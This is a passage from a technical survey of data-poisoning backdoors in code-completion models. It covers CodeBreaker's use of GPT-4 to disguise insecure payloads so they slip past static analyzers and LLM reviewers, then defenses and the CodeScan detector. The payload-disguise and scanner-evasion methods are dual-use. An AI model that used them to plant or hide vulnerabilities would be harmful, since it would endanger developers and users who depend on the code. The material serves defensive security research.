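Output scanning stops COVERT and TrojanPuzzle because the model has to suggest their payloads as ordinary code that a scanner can recognise. Yan, Wang and colleagues presented an attack that avoids this, CodeBreaker, at the 2024 USENIX Security Symposium. The attacker uses GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code so that it does the same thing but no longer matches the scanners' rules. The rewritten payload sits in the working code of the poisoned files, so deleting comments doesn't remove it. The coding model then learns to suggest the rewritten version, and a scanner that missed it in the training files will probably miss it in the output too.

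The attacker in this scenario doesn't know which scanner the victim uses, but this is only a limited obstacle because different scanners rely on similar kinds of rules.

### Three kinds of scanner rule

Yan, Wang and colleagues sorted Semgrep's rules for 247 vulnerabilities into those that check constant values, those that match text, and those that follow the flow of data.

Disabled certificate validation is an example of a constant-value problem. When a program opens an encrypted connection to a web server, it checks that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate for that address. Suppose a company's program skips this check when it downloads the bank details it uses to pay suppliers from a partner's server. Someone who controls the network between the two could impersonate the server and substitute their own account number. An ordinary test against the real server won't reveal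 the problem.

Python's Requests library checks certificates by default, and one argument turns the check off:

```python
requests.get(url, verify=False)              # the constant is visible
requests.get(url, verify=config.check_tls)   # the value is stored elsewhere
```

A constant-value rule looks for calls in which `verify` is `False`. It matches the first line but not the second, which is normal code in a program that keeps its settings in a separate file. The second line may be safe or unsafe, and a static analyzer has to work out which from the code, without running the program. No analyzer can do this correctly for every possible program. For the cases it can't work out, the rule's author must choose between warning about many safe programs and not warning about some unsafe ones. If the rule doesn't warn in those cases, it will miss any payload that turns off the check in a way the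 analyzer can't work out.

Text-matching rules are simpler. One searches for `0.0.0.0`, the address for all network interfaces. But a program can compute that address or read it from somewhere else at runtime, so the server can use it without the text appearing in the file.

Data-flow rules track a value from its origin to the place where it can do harm, such as from a visitor's request to a function that opens a file. They can follow a value through renamed variables and from one function to another. They are weaker at following values through calls to outside libraries, because the analyzer usually doesn't read the libraries' code. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) explain in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* that CodeQL relies on hand-written summaries of how data passes through each library function. If no summary covers a call, CodeQL stops tracking the value there, even though the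 code is still vulnerable.

### Fifteen vulnerabilities and five analyzers

Yan, Wang and colleagues chose five vulnerabilities of each type, produced 50 rewritten versions of each, and ran them through Semgrep, Bandit, Snyk Code, CodeQL and SonarCloud. All the versions passed the first three analyzers wherever these had a relevant rule, but only because the researchers had used those three to select them. CodeQL and SonarCloud played no part in the selection, so their results are more informative. CodeQL caught at least one version of these seven vulnerabilities:

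| Vulnerability | Type of rule | Passed CodeQL | Passed SonarCloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting unknown SSH servers | Text | 62% | 100% |
| Digital signature key too short (DSA) | Constant | 82% | 100% |
| Path traversal | Data flow | 88% | 98% |
| Unescaped template | Data flow | 92% | 100% |
| Regular expression that can stall a server | Text | 92% | 100% |
| Unsanitized input in a web response | Data flow | 94% | 100% |
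| No certificate check | Constant | 98% | 94% |

For the other eight vulnerabilities, every version passed CodeQL, and at least 98% passed SonarCloud where it had a rule for the vulnerability. Averaged over all 15 vulnerabilities, 94% of the versions passed CodeQL.

CodeQL probably does better because it analyses code differently, but the researchers didn't examine the details. They had left it out of the selection because it is slow. Even its best result, 62%, left 31 versions that passed, and an attacker needs only one. CodeQL is also publicly available, so a patient attacker could test against it.

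Standard code transformations were much less effective than the language model. Yan, Wang and colleagues tried 20 from earlier research, and none of the resulting versions of the template or network-interface payload passed all five analyzers. Only two of 102 versions of the certificate payload did.

Later tests suggest that rewriting is only part of the reason CodeQL misses these payloads. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, ran CodeQL on files poisoned with the template payload. It missed 83% of the files with CodeBreaker's lightest rewrite and 53% of those with the undisguised payload from SIMPLE.

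### Results beside the earlier attacks

When Yan, Wang and colleagues repeated the earlier attacks with an added comment as the trigger, they tested CodeBreaker in the same way. This table shows the share of all completions, rather than of prompts, that contained a working payload, averaged over three passes through the data:

| Attack | Unescaped template | No certificate check | All network interfaces | Suggestions left after scanning |
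|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 39.2% | 39.2% | 43.5% | None |
| COVERT | 7.2% | 33.5% | 34.8% | None |
| TrojanPuzzle | 8.0% | 39.6% | 1.9% | None |
| CodeBreaker | 36.6% | 34.8% | 43.9% | All |

CodeBreaker worked about as well as SIMPLE, so rewriting the payloads did not make them much harder for the model to learn. The last column largely reflects the experiment's design, because the researchers picked payloads that all five analyzers missed and therefore counted every matching suggestion as undetected. A company whose scanners use different rules might catch some of them.

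The attack also worked without the added comment. When the trigger context was any Flask function about to render a page, an average of 39% of prompts produced the payload in at least one of 50 completions.

However, a common trigger can weaken the attack. When the trigger for the certificate payload was the line `import requests`, only 5% of completions contained the payload. The fine-tuning data had more than 700 ordinary files that used this library, and the researchers think these outweighed the poisoned files.

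CodeBreaker seemed less likely than SIMPLE to be exposed by prompts without the trigger. After one training pass, the certificate payload appeared in one of 400 such completions, compared with 30 for SIMPLE. But 471 (11%) of 4,124 ordinary files that called `requests.get` also turned off certificate checking. A model can learn this plain version from those files, and it matches SIMPLE's payload but not CodeBreaker's rewritten one. Some of the difference may therefore come from counting ordinary insecure code as SIMPLE's payload.

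### Evading scanners while looking normal

Rewriting the vulnerable code more heavily gets it past more scanners but makes it look stranger. Yan, Wang and colleagues measured the change by comparing the syntax trees of the original and rewritten code, where a similarity of 1 means the trees are identical. The template payload scored 0.88 when it had to pass only the static analyzers, and 0.75 when it also had to pass a review by GPT-4. The certificate payload's score fell from 0.75 to 0.52.

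The same trade-off appeared with CodeQL. In one set of rewrites of the template payload, 26% of the simple versions passed, with an average similarity of 0.77. In the same set, 54% of the more complicated versions passed, but their similarity fell to 0.68. The style of rewriting mattered even more than its complexity. In another set, 92% of the simple versions passed, with a similarity of 0.84.

Heavier disguise also makes a payload harder for the poisoned model to reproduce. The model's attempts at the template payload worked 97.2% of the time with the lightest disguise and 84.6% of the time with the heaviest, which the researchers designed to get past ChatGPT. Many of the failures were suggestions that the length limit cut off before the payload was complete.

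The similarity score is seriously limited because it compares the rewritten code with the insecure original rather than with what programmers normally write. The size of a change doesn't determine how unusual the code looks, since even a tiny change can produce a line that almost nobody would write.

A payload doesn't have to look bizarre to escape a scanner. Cao and colleagues tested rewrites meant to look like normal maintenance. They took 172 real vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages that CodeQL could detect, and had Claude Opus 4.7 change one function in each without removing the flaw. Given three attempts per vulnerability, the model got 26.2% of them past CodeQL. The successful rewrites typically changed only three lines. The researchers themselves judged whether the changes looked natural, and they knew which ones had worked, so the code may look less ordinary to an outsider.

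When the same model tidied up the functions without being told about the warning, CodeQL still reported the flaw in all 172 cases. Ordinary editing therefore seems unlikely to hide a vulnerability.

### Ten developers and a poisoned assistant

Yan, Wang and colleagues also tested whether developers would notice the rewritten payloads. They recruited ten Python programmers with an average of 5.7 years' experience, half of whom had worked as paid programmers. Each completed two tasks in Visual Studio Code. In one, a poisoned model helped them build a web page that displayed product categories from another site, and suggested code containing both the template payload and the certificate payload. In the other, a clean model helped them build a chat server. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about security.

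None of the ten participants removed the vulnerabilities. Nine accepted at least one of the two payloads. The tenth edited the suggested code because they were unhappy with how well it worked, but left the insecure part in place.

The researchers counted five of the six participants with computer security experience as accepting the poisoned code, along with all four of the others. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The study was too small to detect even a large benefit from security experience, so this result doesn't rule one out.

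Suppose programmers without security experience always accept the payload, while those with experience accept it half the time. Given the researchers' threshold for significance, the test would detect this difference only if at most one of the six experienced participants accepted. The chance of that is 7 in 64, or about 11%, so nearly nine in ten studies of this size would miss the difference. With five acceptances out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 36% to almost 100%.

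The study also can't show how well the disguise worked on people, because no participants received the plain payloads for comparison. Developers might have accepted those just as readily. In the larger study by Oh and colleagues, programmers often accepted undisguised insecure suggestions.

### Flagging unusual code

Instead of searching for `verify=False`, a defender could write a rule that flags every request unless it leaves out the `verify` argument or sets it to `True`. Hiding the value would then not help the attacker, because a hidden value would also trigger a warning.

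The drawback is more false alarms, especially if the rule is strict. In *From base cases to backdoors*, Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025) collected 118,749 calls from Android apps that choose an encryption method. About half had the method written as plain text inside the call. A rule requiring this would flag the other half, most of which probably aren't attempts to hide anything.

A narrower rule could flag only unusual constructions. The researchers found at least 60 calls in which the app assembled the method's name from pieces, decoded it, or fetched it from separately compiled code. Their search was deliberately conservative, so the true number is higher, but these constructions seem rare. They can also indicate insecure code, since all ten calls that fetched the name from compiled code used methods the researchers considered insecure.

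The rule should apply only where the strange code affects a security setting, because many harmless programs use the same techniques for other purposes. Yan, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged all 20 harmless examples of one of these techniques. Even a narrow rule will miss rewrites that use conventional code, like those of Cao and colleagues.

False alarms may be tolerable when screening training data. Based on the counts for `requests.get`, about 760 files in a set of 80,000 should call it. Deleting all of them would remove less than 1% of the data, and a strict rule would delete only some of them. The model would have fewer examples of web requests to learn from, but the base model has already trained on many. When the scanner checks suggestions instead, a developer can clear most false alarms by writing the setting out explicitly.

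### Using several analyzers

Running more than one analyzer helps, especially if they work in different ways. Cao and colleagues ran two other tools on 30 of the rewrites that CodeQL had missed. ODGen, which like CodeQL follows the flow of data, caught five, and njsscan, which looks for suspicious patterns near the dangerous operation, caught 12. Together they caught 14, so 16 of the 30 (53%) escaped all three tools. These were nearly all path traversal flaws in JavaScript, and the proportion could be quite different for other weaknesses.

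An analyzer is especially useful if the attacker hasn't tested against it. CodeQL caught 38% of the rewrites for one vulnerability when the attacker hadn't used it to select them, but would have caught none if the attacker had kept only the rewrites that passed it. A company can get a similar advantage by writing its own rules and keeping them private.

Adding more scanners doesn't help if none has a rule that detects the vulnerability. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports that CodeShield, Meta's scanner for generated code, missed every vulnerable suggestion for three of the four weaknesses tested.

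A defender who finds one rewritten payload and searches for copies of it would still miss versions that were rewritten differently. Yan, Wang and colleagues put three versions of the template payload in the same training set, and the poisoned model suggested all three.

### Testing what the code does

Rewriting a payload changes its appearance but has to preserve its behaviour, so a test that checks the behaviour can catch every version. For the certificate payload, a tester can run the program against a server with an invalid certificate. Insecure code will connect when it should refuse, however the attacker has written it. Cao and colleagues recommend this kind of test, or a manual check, before concluding from a missing scanner warning that a flaw is gone. Each weakness needs a separate test, and the test must reach the vulnerable line.

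### Tracing the poison afterwards

If someone does notice a bad suggestion, the company can use it to find the poisoned training files. Gao and colleagues built a tool for this called CodeTracer. A language model first describes the flaw in the reported suggestion. The tool then retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model identifies which contain the same flaw.

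In tests with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, CodeTracer missed at most 1% of CodeBreaker's files on average. It also flagged between 32 and 72 clean files, so most of its warnings were false, but deleting those files removes less than 0.1% of the clean data. After the researchers removed all the flagged files, the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time. Each search cost about $0.33.

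CodeTracer avoids the main difficulty of scanning because it works from a known example instead of a rule written in advance. But a user must first recognise a suggestion as insecure and report it, and none of the ten developers in the CodeBreaker study removed the payloads.

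## How accurately language models review code for vulnerabilities

If a company can't rely on its developers to notice insecure suggestions, it could have a language model review each one first. Language models catch many flaws that static analyzers miss, and newer models are much better than GPT-4 at recognising CodeBreaker's disguised payloads. But their highest scores come from tests that contained only vulnerable code. These tests can't measure how often a model flags safe code, which largely determines whether developers keep paying attention to its warnings.

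### What a model can infer from code

If a function creates a user account and hashes a variable called `value` with MD5, a language model can infer from the rest of the function that `value` holds a password. A rule that judges the use of MD5 by nearby variable names can't make that inference. Many language models can also directly decode short disguised strings such as `aGVsbG8=`, which is "hello" in base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. A text search for "hello" won't match the encoded string.

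Some flaws depend on who is allowed to run the code. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes code at Airbnb that let people who hadn't logged in perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user. GPT-5.5 identified the danger, but Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 described the code only as an unconventional approach. A fixed rule could catch this flaw only if its author knew which of Airbnb's operations require permission.

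Static analyzers miss many vulnerabilities that a better reviewer could find. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares analyzers' warnings on AI-written programs with the results of security tests. In one comparison, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one security test, but the analyzers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6%. In another, the analyzers flagged most working programs, whether secure or not, so a flagged program was only about 1.05 times as likely to be insecure as a working program chosen at random.

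### Open questions and named weaknesses

A company can ask a model an open question, such as "What vulnerabilities does this code have?", or ask whether the code has a specific weakness, such as a missing certificate check. The open question is useful when the company doesn't know what an attacker might have planted, but the model may report a different problem or omit the real one as too minor.

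Naming a weakness in the prompt directs the model to the right part of the code. But the defender has to ask about every weakness that matters, and the false alarms add up. If each question wrongly flags 1% of safe code and the errors are independent, asking about 15 weaknesses wrongly flags 14% of it.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.4

In the CodeBreaker study, Yan, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 the open question about 30 vulnerabilities that they had rewritten to get past it. GPT-4 gave no new warning for 27 of them. It reported no vulnerability for 25, and for the other two it reported only other flaws that the code had contained from the start. For the remaining three, GPT-4 warned about the disguise, which was either base64 decoding or `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

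Such a warning might still prompt a developer to look more closely, so the researchers checked whether GPT-4 also gave it for harmless code. GPT-4 wrongly flagged all 20 harmless samples that used `eval` and 13 of the 20 that decoded base64. The researchers chose these samples for their suspicious features, so the results don't measure GPT-4's false-alarm rate on ordinary code. But they suggest that GPT-4 was reacting to the use of `eval` or base64 rather than to what the code did.

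GPT-4 also gave inconsistent answers. In ten reviews of the same code, it missed a disguised version of the template payload eight times and a payload that put unfiltered input into a web page four times. Repeating the review can therefore catch more payloads, but it also raises more false alarms. If each review has a 20% chance of catching a payload and a 10% chance of flagging safe code, and the company acts on any one warning, three independent reviews raise those chances to 49% and 27%.

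Two years later, Yan and colleagues tested newer models on samples made by the same method. They used the 15 vulnerabilities from the main CodeBreaker experiments and generated 20 samples of each. Ten were meant to evade static analyzers, and the other ten had a heavier disguise meant to evade GPT-4 as well. With the open question, a model could list up to three vulnerabilities. This table shows the share of samples in which each model found the planted flaw:

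| Model | Evades analyzers: open question | Evades analyzers: named weakness | Evades GPT-4: open question | Evades GPT-4: named weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 67.3% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 100.0% |

The improvement is large. GPT-4 found 18 of the 150 heavily disguised samples (12%), and ten of those 18 were path traversal flaws. Its detection rate would have been even lower without this easy category.

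Naming the weakness in the question still helped the newer models. When asked an open-ended question, GPT-5.4 found only three of the ten lightly disguised payloads that accept connections on all network interfaces. It found all ten when the question named that weakness. The earlier misses may reflect judgement more than a failure to decode the payloads, because accepting such connections is often harmless and a reviewer might reasonably not list it as a vulnerability.

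### Why these scores are too optimistic

All 300 samples were vulnerable, so a program that answered "yes" to every question about a named weakness would have scored 100%. For the same reason, GPT-5 mini's lead over GPT-5.4 on the open question doesn't show that it is the better reviewer. It may report more problems, including ones that don't exist.

The samples were also short, so the flaw made up much of each one. Real completions can be short too, but they often depend on code elsewhere in the program. *SecCodePRM* (2026) tested models on partial code and found that general-purpose ones struggled to recognise vulnerable snippets without the full program. A 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for code security performed best in the paper's comparison.

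An attacker today would test payloads against a current model, not GPT-4. Yan and colleagues tried this with the template payload, using GPT-5 to rewrite it and check the result. They then gave the new version to three other models. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly decoded the disguised values in its reasoning, but it didn't classify the result as a confirmed vulnerability and reported none.

GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini gave warnings, but the researchers counted both as incorrect. GPT-5 mini reported template injection, in which a visitor's text becomes part of the template itself. In this code, the text only fills a placeholder in the template, and the flaw is that it isn't escaped. But GPT-5 had also called the undisguised payload template injection, and a developer who followed up GPT-5 mini's warning would have looked at the right line. This result comes from a single payload, so it shows that newer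 models can be evaded but not how often.

### What happens when most code is safe

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced *PrimeVul*, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe C and C++ functions. Because only about 3% of the functions are vulnerable, a reviewer that called everything safe would be 97% accurate, which makes accuracy nearly useless as a measure.

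Researchers often report F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of vulnerabilities found). The 7-billion-parameter model StarCoder2 had an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul, an older dataset, but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. The proportion of safe code explains only part of this drop. BigVul also had many wrong labels, and some of its test functions were exact copies of training functions. PrimeVul removed such copies and tested models on newer code than they had trained on.

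Ding and colleagues gave models pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other with the flaw fixed. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing, even when it reasoned step by step. This result is old, but such pairs are still a good test for models that review completions, because the secure and insecure versions of a completion may differ by only one argument.

More recent studies have tested models on whole projects. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, alongside specialised tools and traditional analyzers. The agents found more of the 265 known vulnerabilities than the other tools did, but they still had trouble with complex code.

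The researchers then ran the tools on 24 active open-source projects and examined 6,442 of their warnings, of which 5,896 (92%) were false. The sample includes warnings from both language models and traditional analyzers, so the 92% isn't a false-alarm rate for models alone. The lowest share of false warnings from any one tool was about 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java. Codex, one of the tools under test, helped label the warnings, but people checked a sample of its labels.

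The most common error was misjudging the role of a particular point in the program, for example by treating harmless data as attacker-controlled. This caused 3,734 of the false warnings. Another 861 came from following the code through too few functions. A reviewer of a single completion sees even less of the program, unless the company lets it open other files.

Smaller models that companies can run themselves may be a poor substitute. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports very low accuracy and many false positives for the open models it tested. Reviewing each file took 30 to 90 seconds on a local server, which is too slow for suggestions that appear as a developer types but could work for checks that run later.

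### Airbnb's own vulnerabilities

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested models on flaws that had actually reached Airbnb's code. They took them from reports by outside researchers, hired testers and the company's own engineers. One test used 40 pull requests (sets of changes that a developer proposes to add to a program), each of which had introduced a known vulnerability. The other used 49 copies of the code from just before someone fixed a vulnerability. The reviewer could open other files but didn't know what flaw to look for, or whether there was one. These are the shares of known vulnerabilities that each model found:

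| Model | In pull requests | In existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

These figures are much lower than the 90% or more in the tests on disguised snippets. The comparison isn't exact, since many of Airbnb's flaws concerned permissions in its own software and were probably harder to recognize than a missing certificate check. The tests were also small, and only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each answer matched the known flaw, which may have favored its own reviews.

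Part of the difference between the two columns comes from the instructions. The pull-request reviewer used the prompt from Airbnb's live system, which limits it to newly introduced problems and favors missing a theoretical issue over raising a false alarm. When GPT-5.5 missed a flaw in a pull request, it reported nothing 74% of the time. The prompt for existing code called for a thorough search and included examples of common vulnerabilities. A company can therefore make the same model catch more flaws by changing the instructions, but this would probably also produce more false alarms, which the study didn't measure.

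In 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 failed to open any other files and reported no problems. Most of these were small changes, such as a new value for one parameter. A poisoned completion can also turn off certificate checks by changing one parameter, so a reviewer that gives small changes less attention could easily miss it.

GPT-5.5 missed a different flaw, the unsafe YAML loader, which Aghakhani and colleagues used as one of their payloads. In three cases, it read a file with this flaw and reported nothing. (Airbnb's version was in Java.) Sonnet 4.6 found the flaw reliably. Newer models may have neither problem, but a company can't know that without testing the model it uses.

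### Disguises in longer files

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested disguises more broadly in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, applying 19 techniques to vulnerable files in four programming languages and having 15 models review them. Without any disguise, the models named the right type of vulnerability in only 11% to 27% of the Python files, which averaged 223 lines. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old, but the low rates suggest that flaws are harder to find in longer files even when nobody has hidden them.

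Disguising Python code helped models find vulnerabilities almost as often as it made them miss them. In 7.5% of the tests, a model missed a vulnerability it had found in the original code, and in 6.7% it found one it had missed before. The researchers suggest that some disguises remove misleading details, such as reassuring names. The most effective disguises hurt detection much more in C and C++, but they rewrite so much of the program that they would be hard to fit into a short completion.

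The models scored far higher when the researchers gave credit for reporting any vulnerability, even the wrong one. By this measure, disguising the code often seemed to improve detection. One Qwen model's score on C code rose from 39% to 80% after the researchers replaced meaningful names with meaningless ones. But every file in the study was vulnerable, so a model that just became more likely to flag strange code would show the same improvement. In practice, such a model would also flag safe code, as GPT-4 did when it warned about harmless uses of `eval`.

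GitHub Copilot and Codex generally did better than the models on their own, though the tests of these products covered only ten files per language. On Python, Copilot with GPT-5 did slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3 alone. Copilot with DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 alone. The choice of model therefore seems to matter more than the product built around it.

### When one completion in 100 is vulnerable

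Suppose a coding assistant writes 10,000 completions, 100 of them vulnerable. A reviewer catches 95% of the vulnerable ones, about the same share as GPT-5 mini did in the open test, but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It gives 95 correct warnings and 990 false ones, so fewer than one in 11 warnings is correct.

The general formula is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of completions that are vulnerable, r is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of safe completions that it wrongly flags. With b = 1% and r = 95%, the result depends mostly on f:

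| Safe completions wrongly flagged | False warnings | Correct warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 50 | 95 | 66% |
| 1% | 99 | 95 | 49% |
| 10% | 990 | 95 | 9% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 95 | 2% |

The top row uses the limit Ding and colleagues suggest for practical tools, and the bottom two use the lowest and highest rates Dahiya and colleagues measured for general-purpose models. If half the code in the test set were vulnerable, the reviewer with a 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 90% instead of 9%.

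A developer who receives 50 completions a day would get about five false warnings daily and a correct one roughly every other day. Many developers would probably start to ignore the warnings. The bug bounty program of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a similar problem. It paid outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), it closed permanently after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

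A company can get higher precision from the same reviewer by having it check only completions that involve a security choice. If 13% of those are vulnerable, the lowest rate for a flagship model in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, its precision rises from 9% to 59%. The company needs a reliable way to pick out these completions, but a broad rule such as "any web request" may be enough, because the rule doesn't have to determine whether the request is safe.

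A language model can also serve as a second check on a static analyzer's warnings. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best techniques for this removed 94% to 98% of the analyzers' false alarms at the large Chinese technology company Tencent. This makes an analyzer much easier to use, but it doesn't help against CodeBreaker, because the analyzer gives no warning about a disguised payload for the model to review.

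### A reviewer that shares the poisoned model

The simplest arrangement is to have the coding model check its own suggestions, which may work even if the model is poisoned. Poisoning usually trains the model to write certain code in a certain context, not to answer security questions differently, and a model can recognise a flaw when asked even if it wrote that flaw itself. But training on many examples of the payload might also make the model less likely to flag it. The studies above used separate reviewers, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

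Letting the same model *fix* the code is riskier. The code it receives may contain the trigger context, so its corrected version could include the payload again. An attacker could also poison the reviewer, just as poisoned defect detectors learn to label vulnerable functions "safe".

A model from another company avoids the most direct problem, but it may have trained on some of the same public code, including the same poisoned files. Different models also share weaknesses unrelated to poisoning. When Yan, Wang and colleagues gave the 30 payloads designed to evade GPT-4 to two other models, Llama 3 missed 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25. Gemini also caught the one payload that Llama 3 caught, so using both would have caught no more than Gemini alone.

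At Airbnb, all three models tended to miss certain kinds of flaws, such as ones that let an attacker exhaust a server's resources. They differed in how well they caught others, such as the unsafe YAML loader. A second model is therefore worth having, but a company should measure how many additional flaws it catches instead of assuming that its mistakes are independent of the first model's.

Agreement among many reviewers can be misleading too. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw, even though some had been assigned to argue against the finding. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

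## CodeScan: testing a model for a recurring vulnerable pattern

Reviewing completions one at a time can catch insecure code, but it rarely shows whether someone poisoned the model, because clean models make the same mistakes. CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues presented at the 2026 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, compares many completions from one model and looks for vulnerable code that recurs.

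CodeScan uses only the text the model writes, so the tester doesn't need the model's weights, its training data or the trigger. BAIT, whose first-token search CodeScan borrows, also works without the weights but needs the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. To use CodeScan, the tester has to be able to write the beginning of the model's answer, which not every chat service allows.

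### Twenty prompts and one added token

The tester first chooses a vulnerability, such as the unescaped Flask template, and collects 20 prompts that should lead to secure code. Yan and colleagues made theirs by cutting off real Flask files just before the call to `render_template`.

CodeScan then works through a vocabulary of tokens. It adds one token to the end of all 20 prompts, has the model continue each of them for up to 60 tokens, and repeats this with the next token. Most tokens reveal nothing. But if the added token is the first token of the payload, a poisoned model tends to write the rest of the payload after most of the prompts. The Flask payload starts with `with`, so two of the completions might be:

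```python
with open("order.html") as f:
    return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()

with open("profile.html") as page:
    return jinja2.Template(page.read()).render()
```

The two completions use different filenames and variable names, which is enough to mislead BAIT. CodeScan removes comments and blank lines, converts each remaining line into a syntax tree, and ignores variable names and constants such as filenames. The completions then have the same structure.

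### Comparing structure line by line

CodeScan starts with the first line of all 20 completions and puts lines with the same structure into one cluster. If the largest cluster has more than five completions and is at least twice as big as the next one, CodeScan follows that cluster to the second line. Otherwise it calculates the entropy of the cluster sizes, which measures how evenly the completions are spread:

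H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of completions in cluster i. With K clusters, H is highest when they are all the same size, and that maximum is log₂ K. If H is more than 85% of the maximum, CodeScan stops comparing. If not, it follows the two largest clusters separately. These invented cluster sizes show the possible results:

| Cluster sizes | Largest ÷ second | H | Maximum H | What CodeScan does |
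|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4, 2 | 3.5 | not needed | not needed | Follows the cluster of 14 |
| 10, 8, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 2.00 | Follows the clusters of 10 and 8 |
| 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 2.32 | Stops |
| 11, 9 | 1.22 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Stops |

The last row shows a quirk of the rule. The maximum depends on the number of clusters, so a nearly even split between only two structures counts as disagreement, even though both are common.

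CodeScan repeats the comparison on each following line, tracking at most two clusters at a time. When it stops, the lines on which the completions agreed become a candidate pattern. In the Flask example, the completions agree for two lines and then continue with different functions, so the candidate contains only the payload. Harmless code after the payload can lower BAIT's score, but it doesn't affect CodeScan's candidate.

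### From a cluster to a verdict

Completions in the same cluster can differ in a detail that matters for security. Suppose 12 of the 16 web requests in a cluster include `verify=False` and the other four omit the argument. CodeScan splits each request into parts, such as the function and its arguments, and takes a majority vote on each part, with "missing" as one of the options. The vote keeps `verify=False`, so the candidate contains the flaw. If only four requests had included it, the vote would have removed the flaw.

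CodeScan then prompts a reviewer language model to check whether the candidate contains the chosen vulnerability. The main experiments used GPT-5 mini, which recognises nearly all of CodeBreaker's GPT-4-era payloads when the prompt names the weakness. If the reviewer finds the vulnerability, CodeScan reports the tested model as poisoned and shows the recovered code, which a company could use to search for the poisoned training files. If CodeScan reaches the end of the vocabulary without finding a vulnerable candidate, it reports the tested model as clean.

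### Why one token is enough

Like BAIT, CodeScan tries only the V possible first tokens and lets the model generate the rest, instead of trying all V^L sequences of length L. With 20 prompts and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes at most 640,000 completions per vulnerability.

The shortcut works because the trigger mainly affects whether the model starts the payload. Suppose 800 of 80,000 training files contain the payload, and eight clean files have the payload's first token at a similar point. That token then leads to the payload in 800 of 808 cases, or 99%. Without the trigger, the model would rarely choose the token itself, so the tester supplies it.

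Shen and colleagues used this idea to derive a lower bound on the probability of each later payload token when the trigger is absent. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1% poisoned data, they calculated a bound of at least 0.78 at every step of a ten-token payload. Their proof assumes that the payload occurs only in poisoned data, but code payloads often start with common words. If 8,000 clean files in the example also used `with`, only 9% of the uses of `with` would lead to the payload.

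Well-chosen prompts probably make up for this. If only 20 of those 8,000 files use `with` where a Flask function is about to render a page, the payload follows in 800 of 820 comparable cases, or 98%. Prompts from the wrong context would not have this advantage.

### Results on 117 models

The main tests used the same 84 poisoned models as the BAIT experiments. The attacks were SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and two versions of CodeBreaker, each with and without an added trigger. Poison made up 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data, much more than the 0.2% in Aghakhani and colleagues' main experiments. The tests also included 27 clean models and six larger poisoned ones, and each scan had a six-hour limit.

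Yan and colleagues also tested the reviewer without the structural comparison. For each added token, GPT-5 mini then had to read all the completions instead of only the recurring patterns. The table compares the two methods on the 84 poisoned and 27 clean models:

| Result | CodeScan | Reviewer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models flagged | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |
| Poisoned models flagged for the right payload | 81 of 84 | 77 of 84 |
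| Clean models flagged | 2 of 27 (7.4%) | 3 of 27 (11.1%) |
| Average runtime | 58 minutes | 2 hours 56 minutes |

CodeScan had 100% recall because it never classified a poisoned model as clean. Its average F1 score was about 0.98 because it recovered the wrong code from three models. This score covers only poisoned models, so the two false alarms on clean models don't affect it.

The false-positive rate is uncertain because there were few clean models. With two false alarms in 27 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%. Even at 7.4%, false alarms would be a problem for a company that checks many downloaded models. If one model in 100 is poisoned and CodeScan catches every poisoned model, only about 12% of the models it flags will be poisoned.

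TrojanPuzzle caused two of the three wrong recoveries. Its payload is missing a word that the model is meant to copy from the trigger. Without the trigger, two models left the word out and wrote broken code, while others filled it in correctly. In another mistake, CodeScan's reviewer misread a meaningless expression as the constant for "all network interfaces".

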